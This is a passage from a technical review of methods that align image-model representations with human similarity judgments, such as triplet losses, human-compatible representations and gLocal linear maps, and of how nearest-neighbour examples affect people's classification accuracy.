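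Two features of the data limit what the result means for explanations. First, the researchers built the triplets by assuming that the two images a person had matched with the central one were also similar to each other. But someone might match a deer with a dog because both are animals, and with a forest because deer live there, without thinking that dogs resemble forests. When training a nearest-neighbour explanation, it is better to keep the answers as comparisons with the central image. Second, the researchers removed triplets with two or more images from the same class, so the gains are weak evidence about choosing among images of a single class, such as moths.

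### Whose judgments to use

People also differ from one another in what they attend to. Andrews and colleagues gave each annotator a set of weights between 0 and 1, one for each dimension of the face representation. On new faces, the model predicted 61.7% of answers when it used each annotator's own weights and 52.8% when it used weights shuffled among annotators. A simple classifier could also use the weights to distinguish members of the two largest nationality groups, or the two largest ancestry groups, with a score of 86% to 88%, where 50% is chance.

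A model trained on pooled answers can therefore learn the largest group's idea of similarity. This won't show up in its overall accuracy if the test answers come from the same pool. The problem appears later, when users from another background find the examples odd. Researchers can check accuracy for each group if they record who gave each answer.

The idea of giving people different weights in a shared space is decades old. Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment*, cite INDSCAL, a method from the 1970s, as an early tool for studying such differences. Chong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of Visual Brain Encoding Models with Individual Perceptual Similarity Judgments*, applied it to DreamSim, a model trained on many people's judgments of image similarity. Eight people each spent up to 45 minutes arranging the same 100 photographs.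 For person $k$, the personalised similarity is

$$S_k(i,j)=\cos(w_k\odot e_i,\;w_k\odot e_j)$$

where $e_i$ is DreamSim's list of 1,792 numbers for image $i$, and $\odot$ multiplies each number by that person's weight for it. A penalty keeps the weights near 1, because 100 images are very few for fitting so many.

On images left out of the fitting, the fitted models' correlation with each person's own judgments averaged 0.314, compared with 0.245 for ordinary DreamSim. The gain of 0.069 is modest, but the correlation rose for all eight people. Some of the gain may come from adapting DreamSim to the arrangement task rather than to the person. But people who arranged the photographs alike tended to get similar models, which suggests that the weights captured individual differences. Spending 45 minutes per person might be worthwhile for an explanation tool with a few regular users, such as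 the radiologists in one department, but for a public tool it is more practical to average the judgments of people like its users.

Experts can differ from models in ways that general benchmarks miss. Rystrøm and colleagues ran their arrangement exercise with two panels of six. One panel, mostly from a Danish think tank, arranged statements about responsible AI and the future of welfare. The other, doctoral students who study AI and society, arranged descriptions of how US federal agencies use AI. Of 32 text embedding models, the best fell 0.16 to 0.27 short of the agreement between experts, on a scale from −1 to 1. The scale equals $2P-1$, where $P$ is the share of comparisons on which two raters agree, so the gap is about 8 to 13 percentage points of agreement. The best model overall ranked only 14th on the Danish part of a standard benchmark.

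In its errors on the Danish statements, the best model relied more than the experts did on shared words and broad topics. For example, one statement was that complicated central regulation leaves Danish municipalities too little freedom. The experts placed it nearer to "It takes too long to revise the Budget Law" than to a statement about social inequality, because the Budget Law is a form of central regulation. The model placed it nearer to the statement about inequality. Crowdworkers who don't know what the Budget Law is might make the same choice as the model, and training on their answers would then reinforce the error.

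A small panel can be enough to choose between models. Rystrøm and colleagues recalculated their ranking with every subset of two to five experts, and on average the ranking barely changed. This stability shows only that the members of a panel agreed with one another, and five of the six Danish experts worked at the same think tank. For some tools, experts are the wrong judges. An entomologist may match moths by their antennae, while a visitor using an identification app looks at the wings, so an app trained on the entomologist's answers could show the visitor examples that look wrong.

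## Training one representation to classify and to match human similarity

Liu and colleagues add a second error term to ordinary classifier training. The usual term penalises wrong labels, and the added one penalises distances that contradict people's similarity judgments. Both terms shape the same representation, so the program still chooses which examples to show from the representation it uses to make predictions. Ross had suggested a similar method in 2018.

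### The combined objective

Each human answer becomes a triplet $(x^r, x^+, x^-)$, which means that the person found $x^+$ more similar to the reference $x^r$ than $x^-$ was. Given a set of labelled images $D$ and a set of triplets $T$, training adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to minimise

$$\lambda\Big[-\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\Big]+(1-\lambda)\Big[\sum_{T}\max\big(d_\theta(x^r,x^+)-d_\theta(x^r,x^-)+1,\;0\big)\Big]$$

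The first bracket is the usual cross-entropy loss. The second is a triplet margin loss, where $d_\theta$ is the Euclidean distance between two representations. With $\lambda=1$ the network learns only from labels, which gives the classification-only representation. With $\lambda=0$ it learns only from human similarity judgments and can't predict labels. Liu and colleagues used $\lambda=0.5$ and called the result a human-compatible representation.

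Suppose the similar item lies at distance 2.0 from the reference and the dissimilar one at 1.5. The order is wrong, and the triplet's loss is 2.0 − 1.5 + 1 = 1.5. Training lowers this loss by pulling the similar item closer to the reference and pushing the dissimilar one away. At distances of 0.8 and 2.1, the sum is −0.3, which counts as zero, so the triplet no longer affects training. Because of the added 1, called the margin, the loss reaches zero only when the dissimilar item is at least 1 farther from the reference than the similar one. Distances of 1.2 and 1.5 are in the right order but still give a loss of 0.7.

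Matching people's distances doesn't have to make the classifier worse, because cross-entropy alone doesn't determine the scale of each axis. In the earlier insect example, the person found insect B more similar, but B was at distance 9 in the classifier's representation and insect A was at 4, so the triplet loss is 9 − 4 + 1 = 6. Training can reduce this loss by shrinking the antenna axis and stretching the wing axis without changing any prediction.

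The network was a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. An added layer turned its output into a representation of 50 or 512 numbers, which fed into a small classifier. The exact value of $\lambda$ made little difference. In simulated data, values from 0.2 to 0.8 all gave at least 99.5% classification accuracy, and the representation put 97% of triplets in the right order, compared with 67% for a representation trained only to classify.

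### Simulated insects

Liu and colleagues first tested the method on 2,000 images of two fictional insect species. The species differ in head and body size, while tail length and texture are unrelated to the label. A simulated person judged similarity by a weighted distance over these four features, so the researchers could control how much head and body size counted. They tried six sets of weights and generated 40,000 triplets for each.

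To test a representation, the researchers showed a simulated person the nearest example from each class, as in neutral decision support, and the person answered with the label of the example more similar to the input. The table shows results for a simulated person who nearly ignores one of the two useful features. This person would be right 92% of the time when judging by similarity to the nearest labelled image. The middle column shows how often the person found the same-class neighbour from the new representation more similar to the input than the one from the classification-only representation.

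| Triplets used in training | New neighbour preferred | Neutral accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (classification only) | – | 89.7% |
| Made from the class labels | 50.9% | 72.3% |
| All of the simulated person's | 89.5% | 88.0% |
| Only those consistent with the labels | 88.9% | 94.9% |
| Only those with both candidates from one class | 89.0% | 96.0% |

The second and last rows are controls. To test whether human triplets help only because they repeat information in the labels, Liu and colleagues made triplets from the labels alone, treating any image of the same class as closer than any image of the other class. Training on these gave worse results than training on no triplets, which Liu and colleagues suspect was due to overfitting. Another reason may be that such triplets encourage much the same arrangement as neural collapse, in which class membership is the only kind of similarity left.

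In the last row, both candidates in each triplet belong to the same class, which means the answer can't reveal the reference's class. These triplets gave the best accuracy in the table, so in the simulation the benefit did come from the person's sense of similarity.

However, training on label-consistent triplets raised neutral accuracy only modestly, by 0.2 to 7.1 percentage points over classification alone across the six sets of weights. The gain was below one point in the two settings where the simulated person's sense of similarity was least useful for telling the species apart.

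### Triplets that contradict the labels

People sometimes judge a moth to be more similar to a butterfly than another butterfly is. Answers that contradict the class labels in this way made up 15.75% of the triplets that Liu and colleagues collected for butterflies and moths, and 20.69% of those for chest X-rays. These shares understate the disagreement, because an answer can contradict the labels only when the two candidates come from different classes. If candidates are drawn at random from two equally common classes, about half the triplets meet this condition. Within that half, people chose the candidate from the wrong class roughly 31% of the time for butterflies and moths and 41% for X-rays. Random guessing would give 50%, so by this estimate crowdworkers' similarity judgments of X-rays contain only a little information about pneumonia.

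In the simulation, a network trained on all the triplets, including these, gave lower neutral accuracy than classification alone in five of the six settings, even though its neighbours looked much more similar. The likely reason is that when a person says a moth looks like a butterfly, training moves that moth closer to the butterfly. The program is then more likely to display it as the nearest moth, and a person who goes by similarity will answer "moth".

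Removing the contradictory triplets before training avoids this, but the representation then matches human judgments less well. On real butterfly photographs, a 50-dimensional representation agreed with people on 76.2% of test triplets when trained on all the training triplets, and on 70.7% when trained on the filtered ones. Filtering also seems to work partly by making the other-class example a slightly worse match. In the simulated setting above, the simulated person preferred the new other-class example to the classification-only one 99.1% of the time without filtering and 95.8% with it. This could be a drawback in a medical dataset, where a healthy X-ray that looks just like the patient's may be what a doctor most needs to see, because it shows that the case is hard to diagnose.

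### Butterflies, moths and chest X-rays

The butterfly study used 200 photographs of two butterfly and two moth species. Eighty crowdworkers each answered 50 questions about which of two photographs looked more like a third, which produced 4,000 triplets for about $76. For the X-rays, 100 crowdworkers supplied 2,000 triplets for $80, drawn from a collection of 3,166 images, half of which showed pneumonia.

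New groups of crowdworkers then classified test images, each shown with one example from every class. They did not see the network's prediction. Each butterfly condition had 30 people, who classified the whole test set. One group saw random examples instead of nearest neighbours.

| Examples shown | Butterflies and moths | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest from each class, human-compatible | 95.3% | 79.1% |
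| Nearest from each class, classification-only | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| Random from each class | 77.5% | 65.9% |

Human-compatible neighbours raised accuracy by 34.8 points over classification-only neighbours for butterflies and by 15.3 points for X-rays. The paper's main reported gains, 17.8 and 13.2 points, are relative to random examples.

Random butterfly examples did well because each class contains only two species. If all four species are equally common, a random same-class example shows the right species half the time. People who recognise a matching species and otherwise guess would then score 75%, close to the 77.5% that Liu and colleagues observed. This does not explain why the classification-only neighbours did so much worse.

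No group worked without examples, so the study didn't measure how much any of these displays added to what people could do alone. *Explanations are a Means to an End* recommends testing such a group first, then choosing explanations for the information they add. The classification-only network was right on 97.5% of the butterfly test images and 97.3% of the X-rays. People with the best neutral display were less accurate than the network, by a wide margin on X-rays.

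The participants were also lay people. For the X-rays, they got brief instructions on where the lungs and heart are and had to pass a quiz. Liu and colleagues expect human-compatible representations to help experts too, but they didn't test this with any. A radiologist already knows what pneumonia looks like and may get less from a pair of examples. Radiologists might also give better triplet judgments, since fewer of their answers would presumably contradict the labels.

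### The persuasive display

Liu and colleagues also tested a persuasive display, which pairs the nearest example in the predicted class with the furthest example in the other class, without showing the prediction. People scored 97.8% on butterflies and 90.0% on X-rays with the human-compatible representation, compared with 79.5% and 77.0% with the classification-only one.

These scores are higher than those from the neutral display, but they mostly measure how well the persuasive display steers people. In one setting of the insect simulation, the simulated person looked only at tail length and texture, which are unrelated to the label, and still scored 100% with the persuasive display. The simulated person couldn't see any relevant difference between the species, so the correct answers can't have been learned from the evidence.

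When the network is wrong, the same display pushes people toward the error, because it pairs the closest example of the wrong class with the most distant example of the right one. The butterfly study could hardly detect this, since the network misclassified only one of the test images. For the X-rays, the effect can be estimated roughly by assuming that people follow the display equally often whether the network is right or wrong. A score of 90% with a network that is right 97% of the time then implies that they follow it about 93% of the time. They would score about 67% at a hospital with different equipment, where the network might be right only 70% of the time. Liu and colleagues advise against using the display in practice and treat it only as a test of the representation.

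### Why accuracy rose when the neighbours barely looked better

Human-compatible neighbours were supposed to help by looking more similar to the input. Liu and colleagues tested this by showing people a test image with two examples from its class, one retrieved by each representation, and asking which was closer. People chose the human-compatible example 53.2% of the time for butterflies, which is barely distinguishable from chance (p = 0.041), and 51.6% of the time for X-rays, which is not distinguishable from chance (p = 0.379). Such a small improvement in similarity seems unlikely to explain a 35-point rise in accuracy.

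It is hard to attribute the 34.8-point gain to better same-class examples alone. Suppose people answer with the label of whichever example looks more like the input, and both displays contain the same other-class example. A person can then switch from a wrong answer to a right one only if the new same-class example looks more like the input than the old one does. A gain of 34.8 points requires this in at least 34.8% of judgments. Because people preferred the new example in only 53.2% of judgments overall, they would have to prefer the old one in about 72% of the rest. That is possible, but it would be strange for a representation trained to find similar-looking images. For X-rays the corresponding figure is 57%, and the overall preference is uncertain by 7 points either way, so better same-class examples could account for that gain.

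For butterflies, the examples from the other class are a more plausible cause. When the network is right, the neutral and persuasive displays show the same example from the correct class and differ only in the example from the other class. With the classification-only representation, replacing the nearest other-class example with the furthest raised accuracy from 60.5% to 79.5% on butterflies and from 63.8% to 77.0% on X-rays, so the nearest ones must have led many people to the wrong answer.

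The simulated insects show that even a display meant to be neutral can help a person choose the right class if the representation separates the classes. The simulated person who looks only at tail and texture would be right about half the time if each example were the best match in its class by that person's own standard. With the representation trained only on triplets, accuracy was close to this, at 56.8%, but with the classification-only and human-compatible representations it was about 75%. The extra correct answers must come from same-class examples that match the input's tail and texture better than the other-class examples do.

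This explanation has a serious problem. Before recruiting people for the butterfly study, Liu and colleagues ran it with a network, trained only on triplets, in place of a person. By this network's measure, the human-compatible example was closer to the input in 70% of same-class comparisons and 97.5% of other-class comparisons. A more similar example from the wrong class should make the task harder. The network also scored 87.5% with both representations, whereas people scored 95.3% with one and 60.5% with the other, so it did not capture whatever caused the gap in people's scores.

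The stand-in may predict similarity poorly for other-class examples, since it matched people's judgments on only about three quarters of the test triplets. Alternatively, people may not go by overall similarity. When a butterfly and a moth have similar poses and colours, the remaining differences, such as the antennae, could be easier to notice, and people could use those to decide. *Representational Alignment Supports Effective Machine Teaching* (2024) gives some reason to take this second explanation seriously, because participants in its experiments who had to label items from a few labelled examples often used strategies other than copying the nearest example's label.

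Independent evidence confirms at least that other-class examples have a large effect. In *PCNN*, Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 60 lay people whether a classifier had named a bird species correctly. One group saw five neighbours from the predicted class, and the other saw one neighbour from each of the five most probable classes. The second group was right 64.6% of the time, compared with 54.6% for the first. The study involved no training on human similarity. The second group rejected 49% of wrong predictions, compared with 22% for the first, but accepted only 80% of correct ones, compared with 91%. About half of the predictions in the test were wrong, whereas the classifier was right on 88.6% of ordinary test images. At that rate, the other-class examples would lower people's accuracy from about 83% to 76%.

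The butterfly result also depends on only 40 test images, a fifth of the 200 photographs. The reported p-value for the difference between 95.3% and 60.5% is tiny (4 × 10⁻¹⁹), but it reflects variation among people, not among photographs or training runs. If the two classes form tight, well-separated clusters, a few training photographs at the edge of one cluster can be the nearest other-class examples for most inputs from the other. A few confusing photographs might then have caused much of the difference, and a model from a second training run might have retrieved different ones.

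Two choices make the comparison less clean. Liu and colleagues picked the versions of each network partly by their scores on the same test images that people later saw. They also used 50 numbers for the human-compatible butterfly representation and 512 for the classification-only one, so the two displays differed in more than the use of human judgments. This difference in size probably didn't disadvantage the classification-only network, which had done much better in the simulation with 512 numbers (87.5%) than with 50 (67.5%).

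On X-rays, the training hardly improved agreement with people. With 512 numbers per image, the classification-only representation put 58.8% of the test triplets in the right order. The human-compatible version got 60.2% when trained on all triplets and 56.1% when trained on the filtered ones. If a fifth of the 2,000 triplets were used for testing, the margin of error would be about 5 points, too large to distinguish these scores. People's accuracy clearly improved (p = 2 × 10⁻⁸), but it is much less certain that a closer match to human similarity caused the improvement.

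A small experiment could settle most of this. The same-class example and the other-class example can each come from either representation, so the experiment would need four groups of participants, one for each combination. If the gain follows the other-class example, Liu and colleagues ran their direct comparisons on the wrong example. They paid about $126 for 161 participants in the butterfly decision study, so four groups of 30 would cost less than $100. Spending somewhat more to include several training runs and a few hundred test images would be better.

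### Training for good decisions instead of similarity

If the aim is to help people decide well, matching their sense of similarity is an indirect way to get there. Hilgard, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Representations by Humans, for Humans*, trained on the decisions themselves. They removed the part of a network that makes the prediction and put a person in its place. If $\phi_\theta(x)$ is what the network computes for case $x$, $h$ is the decision a person makes on seeing it, and $\ell$ is the cost of that decision when the truth is $y$, training looks for the weights that minimise

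$$\sum_i \ell\big(y_i,\;h(\phi_\theta(x_i))\big)$$

Training a network requires computing how a small change in its output would change the loss, and nobody can compute this when the loss depends on a person's decisions. Hilgard and colleagues therefore alternated between two steps. They first collected people's decisions on the current displays and trained a small network to imitate those decisions. They then trained the representation using the small network in place of people. They had to repeat the first step regularly because the small network was accurate only for displays like those people had already seen.

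In one experiment, 12 computer science students looked at two-dimensional plots of three-dimensional point clouds and said whether each showed an X or an O, which is visible only from a suitable angle. The view rotated gradually in response to their answers, and their average accuracy rose from 68% in the first round to 91% in the fifth. One of the paper's illustrations shows an early view in which a machine classifier was fully accurate but people couldn't make out the shapes. This is a small example of the mismatch between a network's representation and a person's.

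In the second experiment, people decided whether to approve loans with the help of a computer-generated face. The network learned from about 5,000 human decisions which expression to show for each application. People were 57.5% accurate without advice, 69% with the face, and 70% when they saw the network's predicted probability. The network alone was 73% accurate. Shuffling the faces among applications with the same predicted decision lowered people's accuracy, so the expressions conveyed more information than the decision alone.

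In a third experiment, training a model on simulated doctors' decisions did something that similarity training can't. Only the doctors knew how long a patient had waited before coming to hospital. An ordinary risk model partly made up for not having this information by using race and income, which discouraged the doctors from adding what they knew. The model trained on the doctors' decisions learned to leave out race and income, and accuracy rose from 89.4% to 100% for one type of simulated doctor.

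The drawback is that this objective doesn't require the display to be evidence. A worried face may lead to a good decision about a loan, but the person can't check it against anything, whereas they can compare an older X-ray with a known diagnosis to the patient's. Training could also produce something like the persuasive display without anyone designing it, since that display scores well as long as the network is usually right. Hilgard and colleagues recognise the risk and refer developers to ethical guidelines for persuasive technology.

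Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, applied a similar idea to written explanations. People judged whether a short text was by a human or an AI, with hints about what to look for. With hints from ordinary language models, they were right 51.3% of the time, about as often as by guessing. Shu and colleagues used 21,263 of these decisions to train a simulator of human readers, then trained a language model to write hints that the simulator predicted would lead to correct answers. In a new experiment, people who saw these hints were right 63.8% of the time, at least 8 percentage points more than with any alternative, including hints from a model trained on what people prefer.

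That last comparison matters for similarity training too, because people may like an explanation that doesn't help them. Similarly, when Ford and Keane used examples as explanations, the typical digits that helped people notice errors were further from the input than its nearest neighbours, with average distances of 6.87 and 4.92.

### Replications and later work

Nobody appears to have published a replication of the human studies by Liu and colleagues, with either the same images or new ones. The first author's dissertation, *Empowering Humans with Machines* (Liu, 2024), reprints the study as a chapter and then discusses teaching people with concepts and examples. Later studies support parts of the argument but differ too much from the original to count as replications.

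The most closely related study is probably *Representational Alignment Supports Effective Machine Teaching*, which tested 480 people who learned to label items from examples chosen by a machine teacher. Students generally did better when the teacher's representation was more like their own. Alignment could also make up for a teacher's errors. Students were about as accurate with a teacher that made no errors and had an alignment of 0.3 as with one that had a 40% error rate and an alignment of 0.8. The pattern was weaker when the classes were laid out in a way that people didn't expect. The tasks were simple and artificial, so the results show that alignment can matter a great deal, but not how much it matters for photographs or scans.

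The evidence on experts concerns retrieval in general. *Accurate and Scalable Multimodal Pathology Retrieval via Attentive Vision-Language Alignment* (2025) gave four pathologists the five most similar slides from an archive while they graded liver cancers. Their average accuracy rose from 51% to 81%, and all four improved, including the most senior. But the comparison was with no retrieved slides, so the study didn't test whether slides chosen to match the pathologists' own sense of similarity would have helped more, or whether random slides with known grades would have helped nearly as much.

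## Correcting a pretrained representation with a linear map

Liu and colleagues trained a network on labels and human triplets together, which changes the network. A linear correction takes less computation and leaves the network frozen. An engineer computes each image's representation $x$ once, then learns a single matrix $W$ so that similarities between the transformed representations $Wx$ predict people's choices. The matrix can then correct every stored representation without running the network again.

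### Learning a matrix from human choices

The similarity between images $i$ and $j$ after the transformation is

$$S_{ij}=(Wx_i)^\top(Wx_j)$$

which is the sum of the products of matching entries. People disagree about many triplets, so the model gives each possible answer a probability. The probability that someone finds $a$ and $b$ the most similar pair, and so picks the remaining image as the odd one out, is

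$$p(\{a,b\}\mid\{i,j,k\})=\frac{e^{S_{ab}}}{e^{S_{ij}}+e^{S_{ik}}+e^{S_{jk}}}$$

This formula is called a softmax. Given $n$ human answers, training looks for the matrix that minimises

$$-\frac1n\sum_{s=1}^{n}\log p(\{a_s,b_s\}\mid\{i_s,j_s,k_s\})+\lambda\lVert W\rVert_F^2$$

The first term falls as the model gives more probability to the answers people chose. The second penalizes the sum of $W$'s squared entries, with strength $\lambda$.

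In the earlier example, the owl was at (1, 2, 2), the aeroplane at (2, 1, 2) and the cat at (2, −1, 2). Without correction, the softmax gives the aeroplane only a 1% chance of being the odd one out. But the combination $3x_1+x_2-3x_3$ equals −1 for both animals and 1 for the aeroplane. If $W$ keeps only this combination, the aeroplane's chance rises to 79%.

Giving each of the three original numbers a positive weight cannot achieve this. The first and third numbers contribute equally to the owl's similarity with the cat and with the aeroplane, and the second contributes more to its similarity with the aeroplane at any positive weight, so the matrix has to mix the numbers as well as weight them.

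### From weights to a full matrix

The early work used weights alone. *Adapting Deep Network Features to Capture Psychological Representations* (2016) applied the method only to animals. The same group, Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths, extended it to six sets of 120 photographs in *Evaluating (and improving) the correspondence between deep neural networks and human representations* (2017). People rated the similarity of every pair within a set from 0 to 10, with ten ratings per pair. The researchers then gave each of the 4,096 numbers in VGG's representation one weight, chosen to predict the average ratings. For four of the sets, the table shows how much of the variation in people's ratings the network's similarities explained.

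| | Unweighted | Weighted, new pairs | Weighted, new images | Reliability of ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture | 0.19 | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| Fruit | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.57 |
| Cars | 0.51 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| Animals | 0.58 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.90 |

In the "new pairs" test, both photographs in each pair had already appeared in training, but paired with other photographs. When the test used only new photographs, much of the gain disappeared, especially for furniture. Weights learned on one set also did worse on another set than using no weights. For example, weights learned on animals explained only 11% of the variation for fruit.

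Peterson and colleagues report that training on five sets and predicting the sixth worked much better, with scores of 0.53 to 0.63. These scores are puzzling because the score for fruit, 0.63, is higher than that of weights trained on fruit itself, and the lowest score is for animals, the easiest set. This pattern would make sense if the scores were measured on the five training sets instead of the one left out.

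In a separate experiment, Peterson and colleagues grouped new photographs by their weighted or unweighted similarities and had participants learn the groups by trial and error. Participants learned the groups based on weighted similarities more easily.

In *Transforming Neural Network Visual Representations to Predict Human Judgments of Similarity*, Attarian, Roads and Mozer (2020) objected that the individual numbers in a representation have no special meaning. Training a classifier doesn't determine which axes it uses, so weighting each number separately depends on an arbitrary choice. They compared separate weights with full matrices on 112,784 comparisons of bird photographs, in which people chose the image most similar to a reference. VGG-16's own similarities predicted 67.8% of the choices, the method of Peterson and colleagues 78.0%, and an unrestricted matrix 90.3%. The unrestricted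 matrix did best partly because it allowed one bird to be more similar to a second than the second is to the first, as Tversky would have predicted.

That matrix had about 185 entries for every training comparison, and Attarian and colleagues were surprised that it didn't overfit badly. The ratio overstates the risk of overfitting, because the matrix could affect the predictions only through the 43,264 similarities among the 208 photographs, fewer than half the number of training comparisons. Accuracy did fall on new photographs, which is the more relevant test because an explanation tool has to handle new inputs.

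### How far a map learned on THINGS carries over

Muttenthaler and colleagues fitted a full matrix for each network in their comparison of training factors, using the THINGS answers. To test on unseen photographs, they assigned two thirds of the objects to training and one third to testing, and discarded every triplet that mixed the two groups. Of the 1.46 million triplets, about 433,000 remained for training and 54,000 for testing.

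The correction helped some networks far more than others. CLIP ViT-L/14's odd-one-out accuracy rose from 46.7% to 60.6%, which is about 80% of the way from guessing to the noise ceiling. AlexNet's rose only from 50.5% to 53.8%. CLIP's representation apparently contained much of the information people use to judge similarity but gave it too little weight, while AlexNet's contained less of it.

The same matrices also improved agreement with two datasets in which other people had arranged photographs on a screen. *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues, 2023) gives figures for a nearly identical map. For CLIP ViT-L/14, the rank correlation with people's similarities rose from 0.36 to 0.73 on 118 photographs and from 0.36 to 0.64 on 144 others. This transfer is much better than that from animals to fruit, probably because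 THINGS covers 1,854 kinds of object. But these datasets mostly compare different kinds of object, so the results are only weak evidence about how well the map would work for comparing two moths.

The correction also makes networks more alike. When Avitan and Golan fitted full matrices to 20 networks, every network's similarities moved toward those of VICE, which learns only from the human answers. Neighbours retrieved after such a correction may therefore reflect the shared human data more than the particular network.

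### Why an unconstrained map does damage

CLIP ViT-L/14 represents an image with 768 numbers, so $W$ has 768 × 768 = 589,824 entries. This is 318 entries for every photograph in THINGS, and more than one for every training triplet in the 2023 experiment. Collecting more answers about the same photographs has limited benefit, because if the photographs hardly differ along some direction of the space, the answers provide little evidence about how much to weight that direction.

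VGG-16 represents each image with 4,096 numbers, but the training data has only 1,854 photographs, so there are at least 2,242 directions in which no photograph has any component. Stretching or deleting these directions doesn't change any similarity in the training data, so the penalty on the size of $W$ deletes them, just as weight decay deletes features a classifier doesn't use.

Features that distinguish similar objects are especially at risk of being lost. No THINGS answer depends on telling two moths apart, so a matrix could map all moths to a single point and still predict the answers well.

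CLIP ViT-L/14 is a strong example of this. Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues compared the map with only a size penalty, which they call the naive transform, with a more careful version called gLocal. The table gives the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) for three pairs of objects.

| | Original | Naive | gLocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Otter and warthog | 0.305 | 0.006 | 0.382 |
| Curry and scrambled egg | 0.303 | 0.005 | 0.401 |
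| Cat and traffic light | 0.285 | 1.379 | 0.982 |

In the original representation, the cat was closer to the traffic light than the otter was to the warthog. The naive map corrected this but made the otter and the warthog almost identical. A classifier trained on a few examples would struggle to tell them apart.

### The three terms of gLocal

The gLocal transform keeps the human data but adds two terms that discourage unnecessary changes. It also adds a constant list of numbers $b$, so each representation becomes $Wx+b$. Training minimises

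$$(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{human}}+\alpha\,L_{\text{local}}+\lambda\,\min_\gamma\lVert W-\gamma I\rVert_F^2$$

The first term, $L_{\text{human}}$, is the softmax loss on the THINGS triplets. Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues call it global because random triplets mostly reveal how people arrange broad categories.

The last term replaces the penalty on size. It measures how far $W$ is from the closest matrix of the form $\gamma I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. Such a matrix multiplies every representation by the same number $\gamma$, so the penalty is zero if $W$ simply doubles every representation. Only the diagonal entries of $W$ affect the choice of $\gamma$, and the sum of their squared differences from $\gamma$ is smallest when $\gamma$ is their average. For a 2-by-2 matrix with 3 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, $\gamma$ is 2 and the penalty is $1^2+1^2=2$.

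With this penalty, a direction in the representation keeps roughly its pretrained weight when the human judgments provide no evidence about it, rather than shrinking to zero. Avitan and Golan adopted the same penalty because strongly penalizing the size of the map can make it predict people's choices worse than the uncorrected network does.

The middle term, $L_{\text{local}}$, uses no human answers, only ImageNet photographs. For each image $i$, it turns the cosine similarities to all the other images into shares that add up to 1:

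$$q_{ij}=\frac{e^{\cos(x_i,x_j)/\tau}}{\sum_{k\ne i}e^{\cos(x_i,x_k)/\tau}}$$

Close neighbours get larger shares, and a smaller temperature $\tau$ concentrates the shares on the closest. If $q'_{ij}$ is the share after the transformation and there are $m$ images, then

$$L_{\text{local}}=-\frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\ne i}q_{ij}\log q'_{ij}$$

This is smallest when the shares don't change. For an image whose three neighbours have shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the sum is 0.90 if the shares stay the same and 1.79 if their order is reversed.

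### Results on few-shot learning and anomaly detection

Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues tested the corrected representations on few-shot learning and anomaly detection. In few-shot learning, a simple classifier learns each class from five labelled images. In anomaly detection, a program is given only normal images, such as images of cats, and must detect when a new image shows something else. Their program rated how unusual each new image was by its average cosine distance to the five nearest normal images. They scored the program by the probability that a random anomaly gets a higher rating than a random normal image.

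The table shows the averages for CLIP ViT-L/14. The last row gives the share of 50,000 ImageNet photographs whose nearest neighbour stayed the same.

| | Original | Naive | gLocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| THINGS odd-one-out accuracy | 46.7% | 60.1% | 60.1% |
| Few-shot accuracy | 67.7% | 47.6% | 69.9% |
| Anomaly detection score | 90.2% | 92.8% | 95.2% |
| Nearest neighbour unchanged | – | 12.2% | 76.3% |

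The naive map lowered few-shot accuracy by 20 points, while gLocal raised it by two and matched people's choices just as well. The gains were largest where broad categories matter. In one test, the classifier had to recognise unfamiliar members of a broad category, as if it had learned "dog" from terriers and then had to label a poodle. Accuracy rose from 65.3% to 71.9%. But for a version of CLIP trained on two billion captioned images, accuracy on textures fell from 69.5% to 68.4%.

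To check that the human answers were responsible for the improvement, the researchers repeated the training but replaced each answer with one of the two images the person had not chosen. The resulting maps performed slightly worse than no map.

The identity penalty seems to provide most of the protection for the pretrained representation. A version without the local term, called the global transform, kept 73.7% of nearest neighbours and had almost the same few-shot accuracy as gLocal (69.92% and 69.91%). One reason may be that the local term puts little emphasis on close neighbours. Even at the lowest temperature tested, 0.1, an image with a cosine similarity of 0.9 gets only 2.7 times the weight of one at 0.8, so thousands of other images together outweigh a few close neighbours.

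None of this worked reliably for ordinary ImageNet classifiers. With ResNet-18, the type of network in the butterfly study, gLocal lowered the anomaly detection score on one standard dataset from 92.2% to 85.0%. Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues suspect that these networks don't represent some of the concepts people use to organise objects. If so, no linear map could bring those concepts out, but changing the network itself might. AligNet changes the network by training it to imitate a teacher model, which Mahner and colleagues say was first aligned with human similarity judgments.

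### Do categories stay in one piece?

Another way to see how a map changes neighbours is to check whether each category occupies a connected, well-filled region. The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors proposed that human concepts are convex regions, so anything between two examples of a concept also belongs to it. *On convex decision regions in deep network representations* (2023) adapted this idea to neural networks. The method links each image to its ten nearest neighbours, finds the shortest path along these links between two images of the same category, and counts how many images on the path belong to that category. The convexity score is the average over all such pairs.

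Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks*, applied the naive map to six pretrained vision models and measured convexity for 27 broad THINGS categories. Odd-one-out accuracy rose by 13.7 points on average and convexity by 3.1, with a rise in five of the six models. The naive map can replace most nearest neighbours, but broad categories stay at least as coherent, so someone looking for an animal would still tend to find animals.

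The relationship doesn't hold in general. In versions of these models fine-tuned to classify ImageNet, the same map slightly lowered convexity in most cases. Fine-tuning had raised convexity by 27 points on average while changing odd-one-out accuracy by less than one point. A network can therefore have convex categories without arranging them as people would. The score also doesn't measure whether the neighbours within a category are good matches, since any animal on a path between two animals counts as correct.

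### The neighbours an explanation would show

If $W$ is exactly $\gamma I$, the distance between any two representations becomes

$$\lVert \gamma x-\gamma x'\rVert=|\gamma|\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

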